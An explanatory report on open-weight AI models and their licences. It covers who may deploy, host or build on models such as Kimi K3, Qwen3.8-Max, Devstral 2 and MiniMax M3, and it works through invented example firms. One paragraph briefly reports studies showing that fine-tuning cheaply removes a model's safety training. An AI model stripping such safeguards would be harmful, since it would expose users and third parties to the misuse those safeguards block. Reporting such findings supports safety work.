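# Open-weight models and commercial use: who may deploy, evaluate and benchmark them

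## What does a developer hand over when it releases a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download and run. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to Claude and the main GPT models without publishing the weights. Being able to download a model is different from having permission to use it. The developer's licence may let a company use the model for any purpose, only for research, or for any purpose until the company's revenue passes a set limit. Governments also have rules about what their agencies may buy and who is responsible for a model after others have modified it.

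### What the weights are and what a holder can do

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with a very large set of fixed numbers called weights, and calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Developers set the weights by training the model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Running the trained model is called inference.

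The weights are stored as a large file. Models range from under a billion parameters to nearly three trillion (Gillin 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). At one byte per parameter, the largest takes up close to three terabytes. A laptop can run the small models, but the largest need a server full of specialised chips and someone who knows how to operate it, so businesses run them for other people.

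The download usually contains the weights, the code for running them and a licence, but not the training data or the training code. If the model was trained to refuse harmful requests, that training is part of the weights, but the download does not include the separate filters that a commercial service may apply to inputs and outputs.

A hospital that has the weights can run the model on its own machines, offline if it wants, so patient records never leave the building. A company can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own examples to make it better at, for example, legal drafting or a language the developer neglected. It can also host the model, putting it on servers and charging others for access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer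 Z.ai, points out that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to the parameters, which the weights provide. Anyone with the weights can test the model for as long and as harshly as they like without the developer finding out.

By contrast, a customer uses a closed model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another over the internet. The customer sends text and gets text back. The provider can log the requests, limit them, close the account or swap in a different model. Some providers also offer fine-tuning through the API, but they keep the adjusted weights. An outside tester has the same access as any other customer, so the provider can watch the test, and the tester can't be sure the model will be the same next month.

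A developer that publishes its weights gives all of this up, and for good. A company can open a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one. A fix reaches only those users who choose to install it. Nor does the safety training hold very well. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and Qi and colleagues, who found that even harmless fine-tuning data weakens it. (Zhan and colleagues managed something similar on a closed model through its fine-tuning API, so keeping the weights private is no guarantee either.)

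After release, the developer's control over a model is mostly legal and depends on the licence and how a court would treat it. Websites that host models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers, but this does not affect copies already made.

### Open weights and open-source AI

People often call all of these models "open source", and for most of them the name is wrong. The body that keeps the definition of open-source software, the Open Source Initiative, finished a separate definition for AI in late 2024. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* rests on four freedoms, which ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* sets out in detail. Anyone must be free to:

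- use the system for any purpose, without asking permission
- study how it works and inspect its components
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- share it, changed or unchanged, for others to use for any purpose

A ban on commercial use violates the freedoms to use, modify and share a model, because all three cover any purpose, including selling. It leaves the freedom to study intact, since a researcher can still open the file. A revenue threshold is milder in practice because a small firm may never reach it, but it still violates those three freedoms because companies above it must ask permission.

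The definition also requires the code, and enough information about the training data for others to understand how the developer built the system. A model under the most permissive licence can still fall short of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data information. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo as releases with weights, data and code together, but these matter mainly to researchers.

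The digital ministers of the G7 have tried to settle the vocabulary. They approved a "Vision on AI openness" in Paris on 29 May 2026 (press accounts tend to date it to June), and the Open Source Initiative spent three months helping to draft it. The document that the G7 ministers approved is non-binding. It sorts open releases into four tiers, all of them free of charge and all including the weights and the code to run them:

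| Tier | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Yes | All of it, or detailed information where sharing is legally or technically impossible | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricted, for example by commercial use, geography or use case |

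Nearly all models of commercial interest fall in the bottom two rows. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that 40 of them were not closed, and that these split evenly between Open Weights and Weights Available, with none in the top two tiers.

In the industry, "open weights" means any model that the public can download, whatever the licence, and the term has that meaning from here on. The third G7 label is narrower. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is widely called an open-weight model, but its licence requires hosting businesses above a certain revenue to make a separate agreement, so under the G7 labels it would be Weights Available.

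Some open-source advocates dislike tiers altogether. When the Open Source Initiative released its definition, OpenForum Europe argued that open source is a yes-or-no matter, because people either have the four freedoms or they don't, and that talk of gradients blurs the test. This seems right for licences, since a company needs to know whether it may use the model. The argument is weaker for data and code, because a developer that publishes its training code and half its data has released more than one that publishes neither.

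### One model and the parties who handle it

Suppose a company called Alder, the developer, trains a model called Heron and publishes it. Alder chooses what to upload and which licence to attach. It may well keep selling its own hosted version, as Alibaba does alongside its open releases, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025).

Alder uploads Heron to a model hub, a website that stores models and lets people download them. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, holds more than 3 million models and is used by more than 200,000 companies, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Nvidia, the chipmaker Huang runs, agreed in September 2026 to buy the hub for about $12.9 billion. Huang promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. It is too early to judge whether that promise will hold, because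 the deal is due to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

Next, a small firm downloads Heron, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on insurance letters and uploads the result as Heron-Claims, a derivative model. By August 2026 Hugging Face counted over 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models alone. Much of the work on derivatives is closer to repackaging a model than to teaching it anything new. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models, describes a growing class of intermediaries who turn the newest models into versions that are practical to deploy.

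A hosting provider then loads Heron-Claims onto its own servers and sells access to it. Customers use it much as they would a closed model's API, and the host can monitor use and cut people off just as Anthropic or OpenAI could. But unlike with a closed model, an unhappy customer can move to another host of the same model, if the licence allows other hosts, or download the model and run it in-house.

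One of the host's customers is an application builder, a software firm that adds instructions, a database connection and a user interface to Heron-Claims. Cursor, the coding tool, is a real company in this position, and it combines models from several developers. The end user is a claims handler at an insurer, who has probably never heard of Heron.

An independent evaluator wants to know whether Heron-Claims treats claimants fairly. It can download the weights and test them, or it can buy access from the host and test what customers actually receive. The two tests may give different results. A city government also wants the claims tool for its own insurance office. Its procurement officer has to consider the whole chain, including who made Heron, who has altered it since and whose servers it runs on.

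One company can fill several of these roles. A bank that runs Heron for its own staff is host, builder and user at once. The Kimi K3 licence, for example, has a separate category for this called "internal use".

### Private rules and public rules

Alder chose its licence, has to enforce it, and can waive it for a paying customer. Lambert describes licences of this sort as contracts governing use. Their legal basis is weaker than it looks, because software licences rest on copyright and it isn't clear that copyright covers weights. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data", with no copyrightable work in it. If he is right, the developer would have to rely on contract or some other right, which may be harder to enforce against someone who got the weights third-hand.

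Public law applies whatever Alder's licence says. Procurement rules govern what agencies and their contractors may buy. Security rules may exclude a model because of its developer's home country. AI law, above all the European Union's AI Act, puts duties on developers and on some parties that modify their models.

So a use that the licence permits may still be against the law, and a lawful use may still breach the licence. If Alder releases Heron under the MIT licence, a short permissive licence that requires little more than keeping its notice, the software firm may sell its claims tool to anyone, but a security rule could still stop the city from buying it. If Alder's licence allows only research, the city would breach it by using Heron even if no law prohibited that use.

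### Why the terms matter now

A few years ago this would have been a niche question, because the best models were closed and businesses mostly used those. Now some of the best models have open weights, and more businesses use open-weight models.

The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in capability by four months on average since January. Its *Open-weight models* page gives a longer gap for cyber capabilities, six to seven months as of October. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a benchmark index. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day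 until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in November. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Adoption is harder to judge because the available measures differ widely. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests on to many models. The open-weight share of the tokens it handled rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. But *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that the same models took only 14% of estimated spending, and *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had one in production in June. A few heavy users with cheap bulk work could account for a lot of the tokens.

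Data from Databricks, whose platform serves larger organisations, show a smaller rise in open-weight models' share of tokens, from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in early November. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that the share had levelled off after September, while OpenAI was cutting its prices sharply. Most large companies are probably still experimenting, since *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found in August that open-weight models were far from the norm in enterprise AI.

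The models companies are now trying out often come with conditions. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, and Kimi K3 was the leading open release of the summer. Lambert classifies both models' licences as custom rather than open-source, and adds that many of the terms in such licences have never been tested in court.

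## Who may build a released model into a commercial product?

A company that wants to build an open-weight model into a commercial product has to read the licence's terms, because licences with the same name can allow different things. In 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and the French developer Mistral AI released Devstral 2, both under a "Modified MIT License". Kimi K2's version requires the owner of a very successful product to show the model's name on screen. Devstral 2's version bars companies with more than $20 million of monthly revenue from using the model at all.

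### Permissive licences

The MIT licence lets anyone who keeps its notices "deal in the Software without restriction". Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026; roughly, "Open-source models no longer want everyone using them for free") reports that DeepSeek put the new weights of V4-Pro under this licence on 13 August 2026, and that Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August.

Apache 2.0 is longer but has much the same effect. It adds a patent licence, which ends for anyone who sues over patents in the model, and it requires people who share a changed version to mark the files they changed. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta chose it for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 10 August 2026. A company can build on any of these models without contacting the developer, and the licence terms stay the same if the product succeeds.

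MIT and Apache 2.0 were written for source code, and neither mentions weights or a model's outputs. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, introduced OpenMDW in 2025 to fill the gap and released version 1.1 on 28 May 2026. OpenMDW is a permissive licence that can cover a whole release, including the weights, code, documentation and any training data, and it expressly addresses outputs. Nvidia adopted it for future models in four families, including its Nemotron language models. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a census on the project's own blog, found 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers. Nvidia accounted for 30 of the 48, so it is the licence's main user for now, though the American developers Arcee AI and Poolside also use it.

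The census found that the licence shown on a model's hub page can differ from the licence file in the download, as happened with OpenSeek-Small-v1 from the Chinese institute BAAI. Licence announcements can also mislead product builders. Nvidia's applied only to future releases, so older models in the same families kept their old terms.

Nor does a permissive licence on one model carry over to models that others make from it. The Chinese developer MiniMax fine-tuned its Music 3 model from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which is under Apache 2.0. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* warns that people see the Apache notice in the licence file and assume it covers Music 3. In fact MiniMax put Music 3 under its own licence, which requires written permission from companies with $20 million or more in yearly revenue. (Comfy sells those permissions, so it has an interest in people knowing this.)

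### Naming duties

For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI (2025) added one paragraph to the MIT license. If a commercial product that uses the model has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its owner must "prominently display" "Kimi K2" on the user interface. The revenue threshold equals $240 million a year from one product, so very few builders will ever have to do this. Moonshot AI kept the clause for K2.5 in January 2026 and changed only the name to display.

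People disagree about how to classify a licence like this. ScanCode's licence database, a reference for companies that check the software they depend on, lists Moonshot AI's K2 licence as "Permissive". The software developer Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, puts it among the licences that fail the Open Source Initiative's definition. For practical purposes ScanCode's classification is better, since a company can do anything it likes with K2 and at most has to disclose that it uses it. But a compliance tool that relies on the category alone would never warn a large company about the labelling requirement.

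Other developers require the label from much smaller businesses. MiniMax requires every commercial user of M3, a model from June 2026, to show "Built with MiniMax M3", however small the user, though a line on an about page or in the documentation is enough. Meta requires a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label on products that use its latest open release, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). The label costs nothing to display, but some builders will mind it because it lets customers and rivals see which model the product runs on and how easily they could use it themselves.

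### User and revenue thresholds

The best-known user threshold is in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). A company needs a separate licence from Meta if its products and those of its affiliates together had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the model's release. Meta can refuse, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, points out that the company has no rights until Meta grants the licence.

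Only the largest consumer technology firms have that many users, so the clause mainly keeps Meta's direct competitors from using Llama for free. Other companies can rely on the license as they grow, because Meta counts users only once, at the release date. A startup that had a million users in September 2024 can keep using Llama 3.2 even if it grows to a billion, but it would have to count again for the next version.

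Devstral 2, a coding model from December 2025, has a much lower limit. Under Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), "You are not authorized to exercise any rights" if your company's global consolidated revenue was above $20 million in the preceding month. As VentureBeat explains, a company over the limit can't use the model even internally without buying a commercial licence. The same limit applies to every derivative of Devstral 2, including those made by third parties.

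Mistral AI could have drafted this clause more carefully. It refers to "this restriction in (b)", but the licence has no paragraph (b). It also counts the revenue of the user's employer so, read literally, it bars someone who works for a supermarket chain from running Devstral 2 at home as a hobby. Because only the preceding month's revenue counts, a toy maker that takes in $8 million in most months and $30 million in December would lose its rights every January and regain them in February. Mistral AI presumably doesn't intend to enforce the clause this way, but a company's lawyers may still prefer a different model.

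Companies above the threshold can ask Mistral AI for a commercial licence, which it grants at its sole discretion, or use the model on Mistral AI's own paid servers. The threshold therefore also steers these companies towards buying from Mistral AI. This seems inconsistent with the launch announcement, *Introducing: Devstral 2 and Mistral Vibe CLI* (2025), which describes Devstral 2 as "open-source and permissively licensed". Mistral AI later used the "Modified MIT" label for Mistral Medium 3.5 as well, according to the model card recorded by ConductAtlas.

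MiniMax chose a gentler measure for M3, based on the yearly revenue of the products that use the model, regardless of how rich the company is. If that revenue is below $20 million, the builder only has to display the label and send MiniMax a single email, but above that the builder needs written authorisation first. The whole product's revenue counts, even if the model does very little in it. An airline that used M3 to summarise reviews in its booking app would probably have to count the app's ticket sales.

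Alibaba's flagship Qwen3.8-Max (2026) is free for most applications, but Huxiu reports that two kinds of business need an agreement once the company and its affiliates together earn more than $50 million. The first is selling access to the model itself, which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 licence also restricts. The second is selling what Alibaba calls an "AI Work Assistant", meaning coding and office productivity tools such as Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork. Translation tools and shopping assistants are exempt. Alibaba seems happy for others to build on its best open model, provided they don't use it to compete with its own products.

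Meta's Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October 2026, has looser terms for product builders. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says only that "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free. According to Riley, developers who adapt the model or ship it inside their own software pay nothing at any size, and the $20 million revenue threshold applies only to companies that sell the model as a hosted service. These terms matter because the model had little American competition at the time. Two days after the release, Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, rated it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin".

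### Prior permission for any commercial use

The strictest terms require every business, whatever its size, to get permission for commercial use. For M2.7, released in April 2026, MiniMax (2026) adapted the MIT license text to limit use to non-commercial purposes and prohibit any commercial use "without obtaining a separate, prior written authorization".

MiniMax defined commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Its examples include charging for a product that relies on the model, using an API to the model in support of a business, and deploying a fine-tuned version for any commercial purpose. But a separate list of free uses includes "personal use", such as running the model on one's own machine for coding and for developing applications.

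Users noticed this gap. In a discussion titled *license* on the model's Hugging Face page, someone asked whether they needed permission to download M2.7 and use it to write a commercial application. One could reasonably argue that they don't, because the finished application doesn't contain the model and the licence expressly allows coding. One could also reasonably argue that they do, because a person who writes software to sell it is using the model for commercial advantage, which is hard to call personal use. A hobbyist who later decides to charge for an app is probably safe, and a software company that gives M2.7 to forty engineers probably isn't. Most cases are less clear, and the only certain way to settle them is to email MiniMax.

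### The same company under different licences

The thresholds measure different things over different periods, although the recurring figure of $20 million makes them look similar. A company can be far below one and far above another.

Marlow and Finch are invented companies, each with far fewer than 100 million users. Marlow is an insurer's software arm with revenue of $300 million a year, or $25 million a month. It wants to add an open-weight model to a claims tool that earns $6 million a year. Finch is a startup whose only product, an office assistant, earns $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month. The last column of the table shows Finch's position if Marlow buys it and leaves the product unchanged.

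| Model and date | What the licence measures | Marlow's claims tool | Finch's office assistant | Finch after Marlow buys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (September 2024) | Monthly users of all the group's products at release: 700 million | Free, with label | Free, with label | Free, with label |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | The product's monthly users (100 million) or monthly revenue ($20 million) | Free | Free | Free |
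| Devstral 2 (December 2025) | The company's revenue in the preceding month: $20 million | No rights | Free | Unclear |
| MiniMax M2.7 (April 2026) | Nothing | Permission needed | Permission needed | Permission needed |
| MiniMax M3 (June 2026) | Yearly revenue of the products that use the model: $20 million | Label and one email | Label and permission | Label and permission |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | Revenue of the company and its affiliates ($50 million), for certain products only | Probably free | Free | Agreement needed |

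Marlow can't use Devstral 2 but can use M3 after sending an email. Finch can use Devstral 2 freely, and could grow eightfold before losing that right, but it needs MiniMax's permission to use M3.

The purchase matters most for Qwen3.8-Max, because Alibaba counts affiliates' revenue. Finch's product and customers stay the same, but the group now earns $330 million, and an office assistant is one of the restricted products. For Devstral 2, the answer depends on whether the "consolidated" revenue of "your company" includes its parent's revenue. Accountants normally include a company's subsidiaries but not its parent, which would leave Finch below the limit. But any engineers who moved to Marlow's payroll would be over it, because their employer's revenue counts. A company that buys startups would do well to check which models they run on.

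Product revenue is the fairest measure, since it comes closest to what the builder earns from the model, but the developer has to trust the builder's accounts. Company revenue is easier to check, especially for listed companies, but a limit based on it shuts out even a large firm's smallest experiment. Counting the whole group stops a large company from putting the model in a small subsidiary to stay under the limit. The number of users is a poor measure of ability to pay, because a free app with millions of users can earn less than a specialist tool with a few hundred.

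MiniMax's terms for M3 depend on the product's revenue, while its terms for Music 3 depend on the company's revenue. A builder that used both models would have to calculate both figures.

### Restrictions on the product itself

Some terms apply however small the company is, because they concern what the product does or where its maker is based.

One of them restricts training other models. Suppose Marlow has a large model write 50,000 sample claims letters, then trains a much smaller model on them so the tool costs less to run. This is called distillation, and it is how Meta made Muse Glimmer from its own larger Muse model. A custom model licence from MiniMax (separate from the M2.7 and M3 licences) would bar Marlow from using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". The ban has no exception for companies that, like Marlow, aren't trying to compete with MiniMax.

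Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 had a similar ban. Meta dropped it with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and since then companies have been able to train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the name of any such model they distribute. MIT and Apache 2.0 have no such ban, and neither do the M2.7 and M3 licences, although M2.7's other terms are strict.

M2.7 and M3 come with the same acceptable use policy, a list of five forbidden uses. The builder agrees not to engage in these uses or "allow others to use" the model for them, so it needs matching terms with its own customers. The bans on illegal content, harm to minors, harmful disinformation and the promotion of discrimination will affect few legitimate businesses. The fifth ban, on helping "any military purpose", could affect ordinary companies. A firm that sells payroll or parts-ordering software to an army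 might well be in breach.

Riley reports that military and critical infrastructure uses are off limits for Muse Spark Open too. The second category could be very wide, since the US government's list of critical infrastructure sectors includes healthcare and financial services. On that definition, Marlow's claims tool might be forbidden. If Meta means only the systems that control things like power grids and water plants, the restriction wouldn't affect Marlow's tool. An insurer should find out which definition applies before it builds anything.

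Some licences exclude whole countries. The licence for MiniMax's H3, a 2026 video model, gives no rights to users in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Huxiu reports that Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, attributed the American exclusion to a lawsuit in which Hollywood studios accuse the company of infringing copyright with generated video, and that MiniMax attributed the other three to regulation that is still changing. Organisations there can apply for permission if they promise to take suitable compliance measures.

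The exclusion covers only the weights. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to AI models, notes that MiniMax offers H3 through its API worldwide "with built-in safeguards". An American advertising agency can therefore make videos with H3 on MiniMax's servers but can't run it on its own servers. This makes sense for MiniMax, which can filter API requests for famous film characters.

Atlas Cloud reads the territorial exclusion as covering the videos H3 generates as well as the model itself. A studio in Brazil could then run H3 lawfully but still breach the exclusion by using the clips in an American campaign. If this is right, the exclusion also limits where H3's users can do business.

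Meta's Llama 3.2 licence gives companies based in the European Union no rights to the versions that handle images. These companies may still use a product that someone outside the EU has built with those versions.

### How the terms changed

Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023 for research only and approved access case by case. The weights leaked within about a week, but the many people who obtained them that way had no right to use them commercially. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 and allowed commercial use by companies with fewer than 700 million users. Alibaba's first Qwen models, also from 2023, required companies with more than 100 million users to apply for permission.

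Competition then led model makers to loosen their terms. Alibaba moved most Qwen models to Apache 2.0 to attract developers, and Willison described all of the new Qwen releases in July 2025 as Apache-licensed. Z.ai's first ChatGLM model was for non-commercial research, the next two allowed commercial use after registration, and from GLM-4.5 on it used MIT. Google released earlier Gemma models under its own terms, which prohibited certain uses and let it restrict anyone it reasonably believed was breaking them. It released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in 2026.

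As early as April 2025, Willison thought Llama's licence was "just limiting enough" to make people choose another model, given the good alternatives from Google, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. When Meta returned with Muse Glimmer in August 2026, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called its "clean Apache 2.0 license" a step up from the old licences.

MiniMax has switched between looser and stricter licences more than any other developer. It released M1 under Apache 2.0, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, but released M2.5 in February 2026 under a custom licence (MiniMax, 2026). M2.7's licence introduced the ban on unauthorised commercial use in April, and M3's replaced it with the $20 million threshold about two months later. Users had complained about M2.7, and Huxiu quotes one who thanked the company for listening. The complaints probably played a part in the change,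 though MiniMax may also have found that few companies asked for permission when similar models were available under MIT.

The M3 licence's opening grant covers only "non-commercial purposes", and the next clause sets conditions for commercial use but never clearly grants it. Some developers told MiniMax that the definition of commercial use was vague. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3*, a catalogue page for trying the model out, lists M3 as "ready for non-commercial use". That may only reflect the terms of NVIDIA's trial service, but a builder who relied on it alone would wrongly rule the model out.

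Since summer 2026, the strongest models, including Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark Open, have again had more restrictive licenses. Older releases keep their terms, so a company that built on an Apache-licensed Qwen model can continue using it, and the new conditions apply only if it upgrades to a restricted model.

### Why small models come with fewer conditions

Several developers now release a small model under a permissive licence and put restrictions on the large one:

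| Developer | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI (December 2025) | Devstral Small 2, 24 billion parameters, Apache 2.0 | Devstral 2, 123 billion, company revenue threshold |
| Alibaba (2026) | Qwen3.8-27B, Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-Max, group revenue threshold for some products |
| Meta (August and October 2026) | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion, Apache 2.0 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion, limited commercial terms |

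One reason is that small models have a lot of competition. If Alibaba restricted its 27-billion-parameter model, a user could switch to Muse Glimmer in an afternoon. The people who download small models also tend to be individuals and small firms running them on their own machines, who would pay little and are hard to find. The company that makes the model gains more if they learn its tools, publish fine-tuned versions and perhaps buy something bigger later. Huxiu describes Alibaba's small models as this kind of funnel.

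Large models cost the most to train and have fewer substitutes. They also need expensive servers, so the companies able to run them at scale are mostly large ones that can afford to pay. Those companies are also the most likely to take customers from the developer's own API. Restricting commercial use of the flagship model therefore affects few people, mainly the ones who matter to the developer's business. The developer will still lose some builders to unrestricted models that are nearly as good.

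DeepSeek kept its flagship V4-Pro under the MIT license, which lets others sell access to the model, and raised its API prices on the same day. The peak-hour price for output went from 6 yuan per million tokens to 27. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that third parties couldn't match the company's costs for running the model. If he is right, competing hosts pose little threat to DeepSeek, though the higher prices give them more room to undercut it. Nvidia has a different reason to offer permissive terms, since it sells the chips that people need to run any of these models.

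Size doesn't fully explain the terms either. On 26 August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental preview of its next architecture, under stricter terms than Qwen3.8-Max. These terms drop the $50 million threshold and require anyone who sells a coding or office assistant built on the model to get a licence before any commercial use. A startup like Finch could build its assistant on Qwen3.8-Max for free but would need Alibaba's permission to use Flash-Next.

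## Who may sell access to a released model as a hosted service?

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses let anyone host a model and sell access to it without asking permission. This is a problem for developers because hosts can sell the same model as the developer's own API without having paid to train it. In 2026 several developers added hosting clauses, which require some or all hosts to sign an agreement or pass a review first.

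### The Kimi K3 licence, clause by clause

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026. The licence is about a page long and builds on the MIT text. Anyone who obtains a copy may run, change, fine-tune, deploy and sell the weights, inference code and training code. Clause 1 requires users to keep the notices and obey the law, and most users have no other duties.

Clause 2 is the hosting clause. It defines "Model as a Service" as giving a third party access to language model inference or fine-tuning in a way that lets them "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". An ordinary API is the plain case, since the customer writes the whole prompt and chooses settings such as how random the answers should be. The definition leaves out two activities:

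- end-user products in which the model's capabilities are "solely embedded within specific features or harnesses" (a harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and steers it through a task, as in a coding agent)
- the "mere relaying" of requests to models that someone else hosts, which is what a gateway like Vercel's does

A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if it or one of its affiliates operates a Model as a Service business and their combined revenue exceeded $20 million "over any consecutive 12 months".

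Neither test depends much on K3. The definition covers access to any language model, so a company that hosts only Llama has such a business, and the revenue includes everything the group earns. A supermarket group with $4 billion in sales would meet both tests if it owned a small software firm that sells access to a Portuguese language model for $300,000 a year.

Clause 2 also restricts more than hosting K3, though summaries tend to describe it as a hosting rule. A company that meets both tests needs the agreement before it uses K3, or anything derived from K3, "for any commercial purpose". The supermarket group would need one to put K3 into its recipe app, while a rival chain with no software firm could build the same app without one. The exclusion for embedded products doesn't help the group, because it only settles whether an activity counts as Model as a Service, and the group already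 owns a business that does.

The licence sets no price, no deadline for a reply and no grounds on which Moonshot AI must agree. In practice the two sides negotiate, probably over a share of the host's revenue. The technology blog Interconnected points out that hosts used to just download a model but now have a legal relationship with its developer, which may worry American hosts if the US government restricts dealings with the company.

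The phrase "any consecutive 12 months" has no start or end date, so a host that earned $22 million in 2024 and $9 million a year since then is over the threshold if old years count. Moonshot AI more likely means recent revenue, but the wording doesn't limit it to that. The agreement also has to come before the use, and there is no grace period, so a growing host that passes $20 million without an agreement would have to stop selling K3 that day.

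Clause 3 keeps the naming duty from the K2 licence, with "Kimi K3" as the name to display and the same thresholds of 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Clause 2 also uses a $20 million figure, but it covers the whole group's revenue over a year, while the one in clause 3 covers a single product's revenue over a month.

Clause 4 exempts two kinds of use from both the agreement and the naming duty. The first is internal use, which means use that doesn't make the model, "its outputs, or its underlying capabilities" available to third parties. A cloud company can therefore give K3 to its accountants without an agreement. But "outputs" is a broad term. If the company's programmers write code with K3 and ship it in a product, the output has reached third parties, and the same is true of a press release written with K3. On a strict reading, little of the office work at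 a software company is internal. Moonshot AI may not care about press releases, but the companies that rely on this exemption are mostly large, and their lawyers will read it strictly.

The second exempt use is K3 "accessed through Moonshot AI's official products or certified inference partners". A cloud company that doesn't want to negotiate can build on K3 by buying access from Moonshot AI or a partner. A very large product that does so doesn't have to show the name, so the labeling requirement in effect applies to those that host K3 themselves.

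Moonshot AI doesn't define "certified inference partners" in the licence, which matters for customers of a small host that needs no agreement and has no certificate. These customers have never downloaded the weights, so they may not be licensees. But Moonshot AI would probably not have exempted the customers of certified partners if hosted customers had no duties. A very popular app that buys K3 from an uncertified host should therefore probably display the name.

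Clause 5 disclaims all warranties, including for the model's outputs. The licence has no list of forbidden uses, unlike MiniMax's, and gives Moonshot AI no right to inspect a company's accounts.

Willison (2026) noted on 27 July that the gateway OpenRouter already listed seven providers of K3, most of them charging the same as Moonshot AI, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. He also credited Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

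On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, one user objected that every host needs permission in practice, because the hardware costs around $1 million and no company earning under $20 million could afford it. That goes too far, since a start-up with investors can buy or rent a server at that price. Another user made the better point that the clause counts revenue, not profit. Hosts have high revenue but spend most of it on computing. At Moonshot AI's price, a host reaches $20 million after selling about 1.3 trillion output tokens, even if it does so at a loss.

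### Did Kimi K3.1 Pro change the terms?

Moonshot AI published the weights of its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The hub page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a licence called "kimi-k3.1-pro", so the model has its own licence rather than K3's.

A new name is weak evidence of new terms. The naming requirement includes the model's name, so Moonshot AI had to edit the license text anyway, and that was its only edit between K2 and K2.5. The hosting clause is probably still there. Still, a company that hosts K3 should compare the two texts before it switches and check whether its agreement with Moonshot AI covers later models or only K3.

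### Qwen3.8: hosts and work assistants

Alibaba's Qwen team calls its large downloadable model Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and uses "Qwen3.8-Max" for the official hosted version, which adds image input and other features. The download's licence also uses the Max name. A third-party host that advertises the downloaded model as "Qwen3.8-Max" is therefore offering a text-only model under the name of a version with more features.

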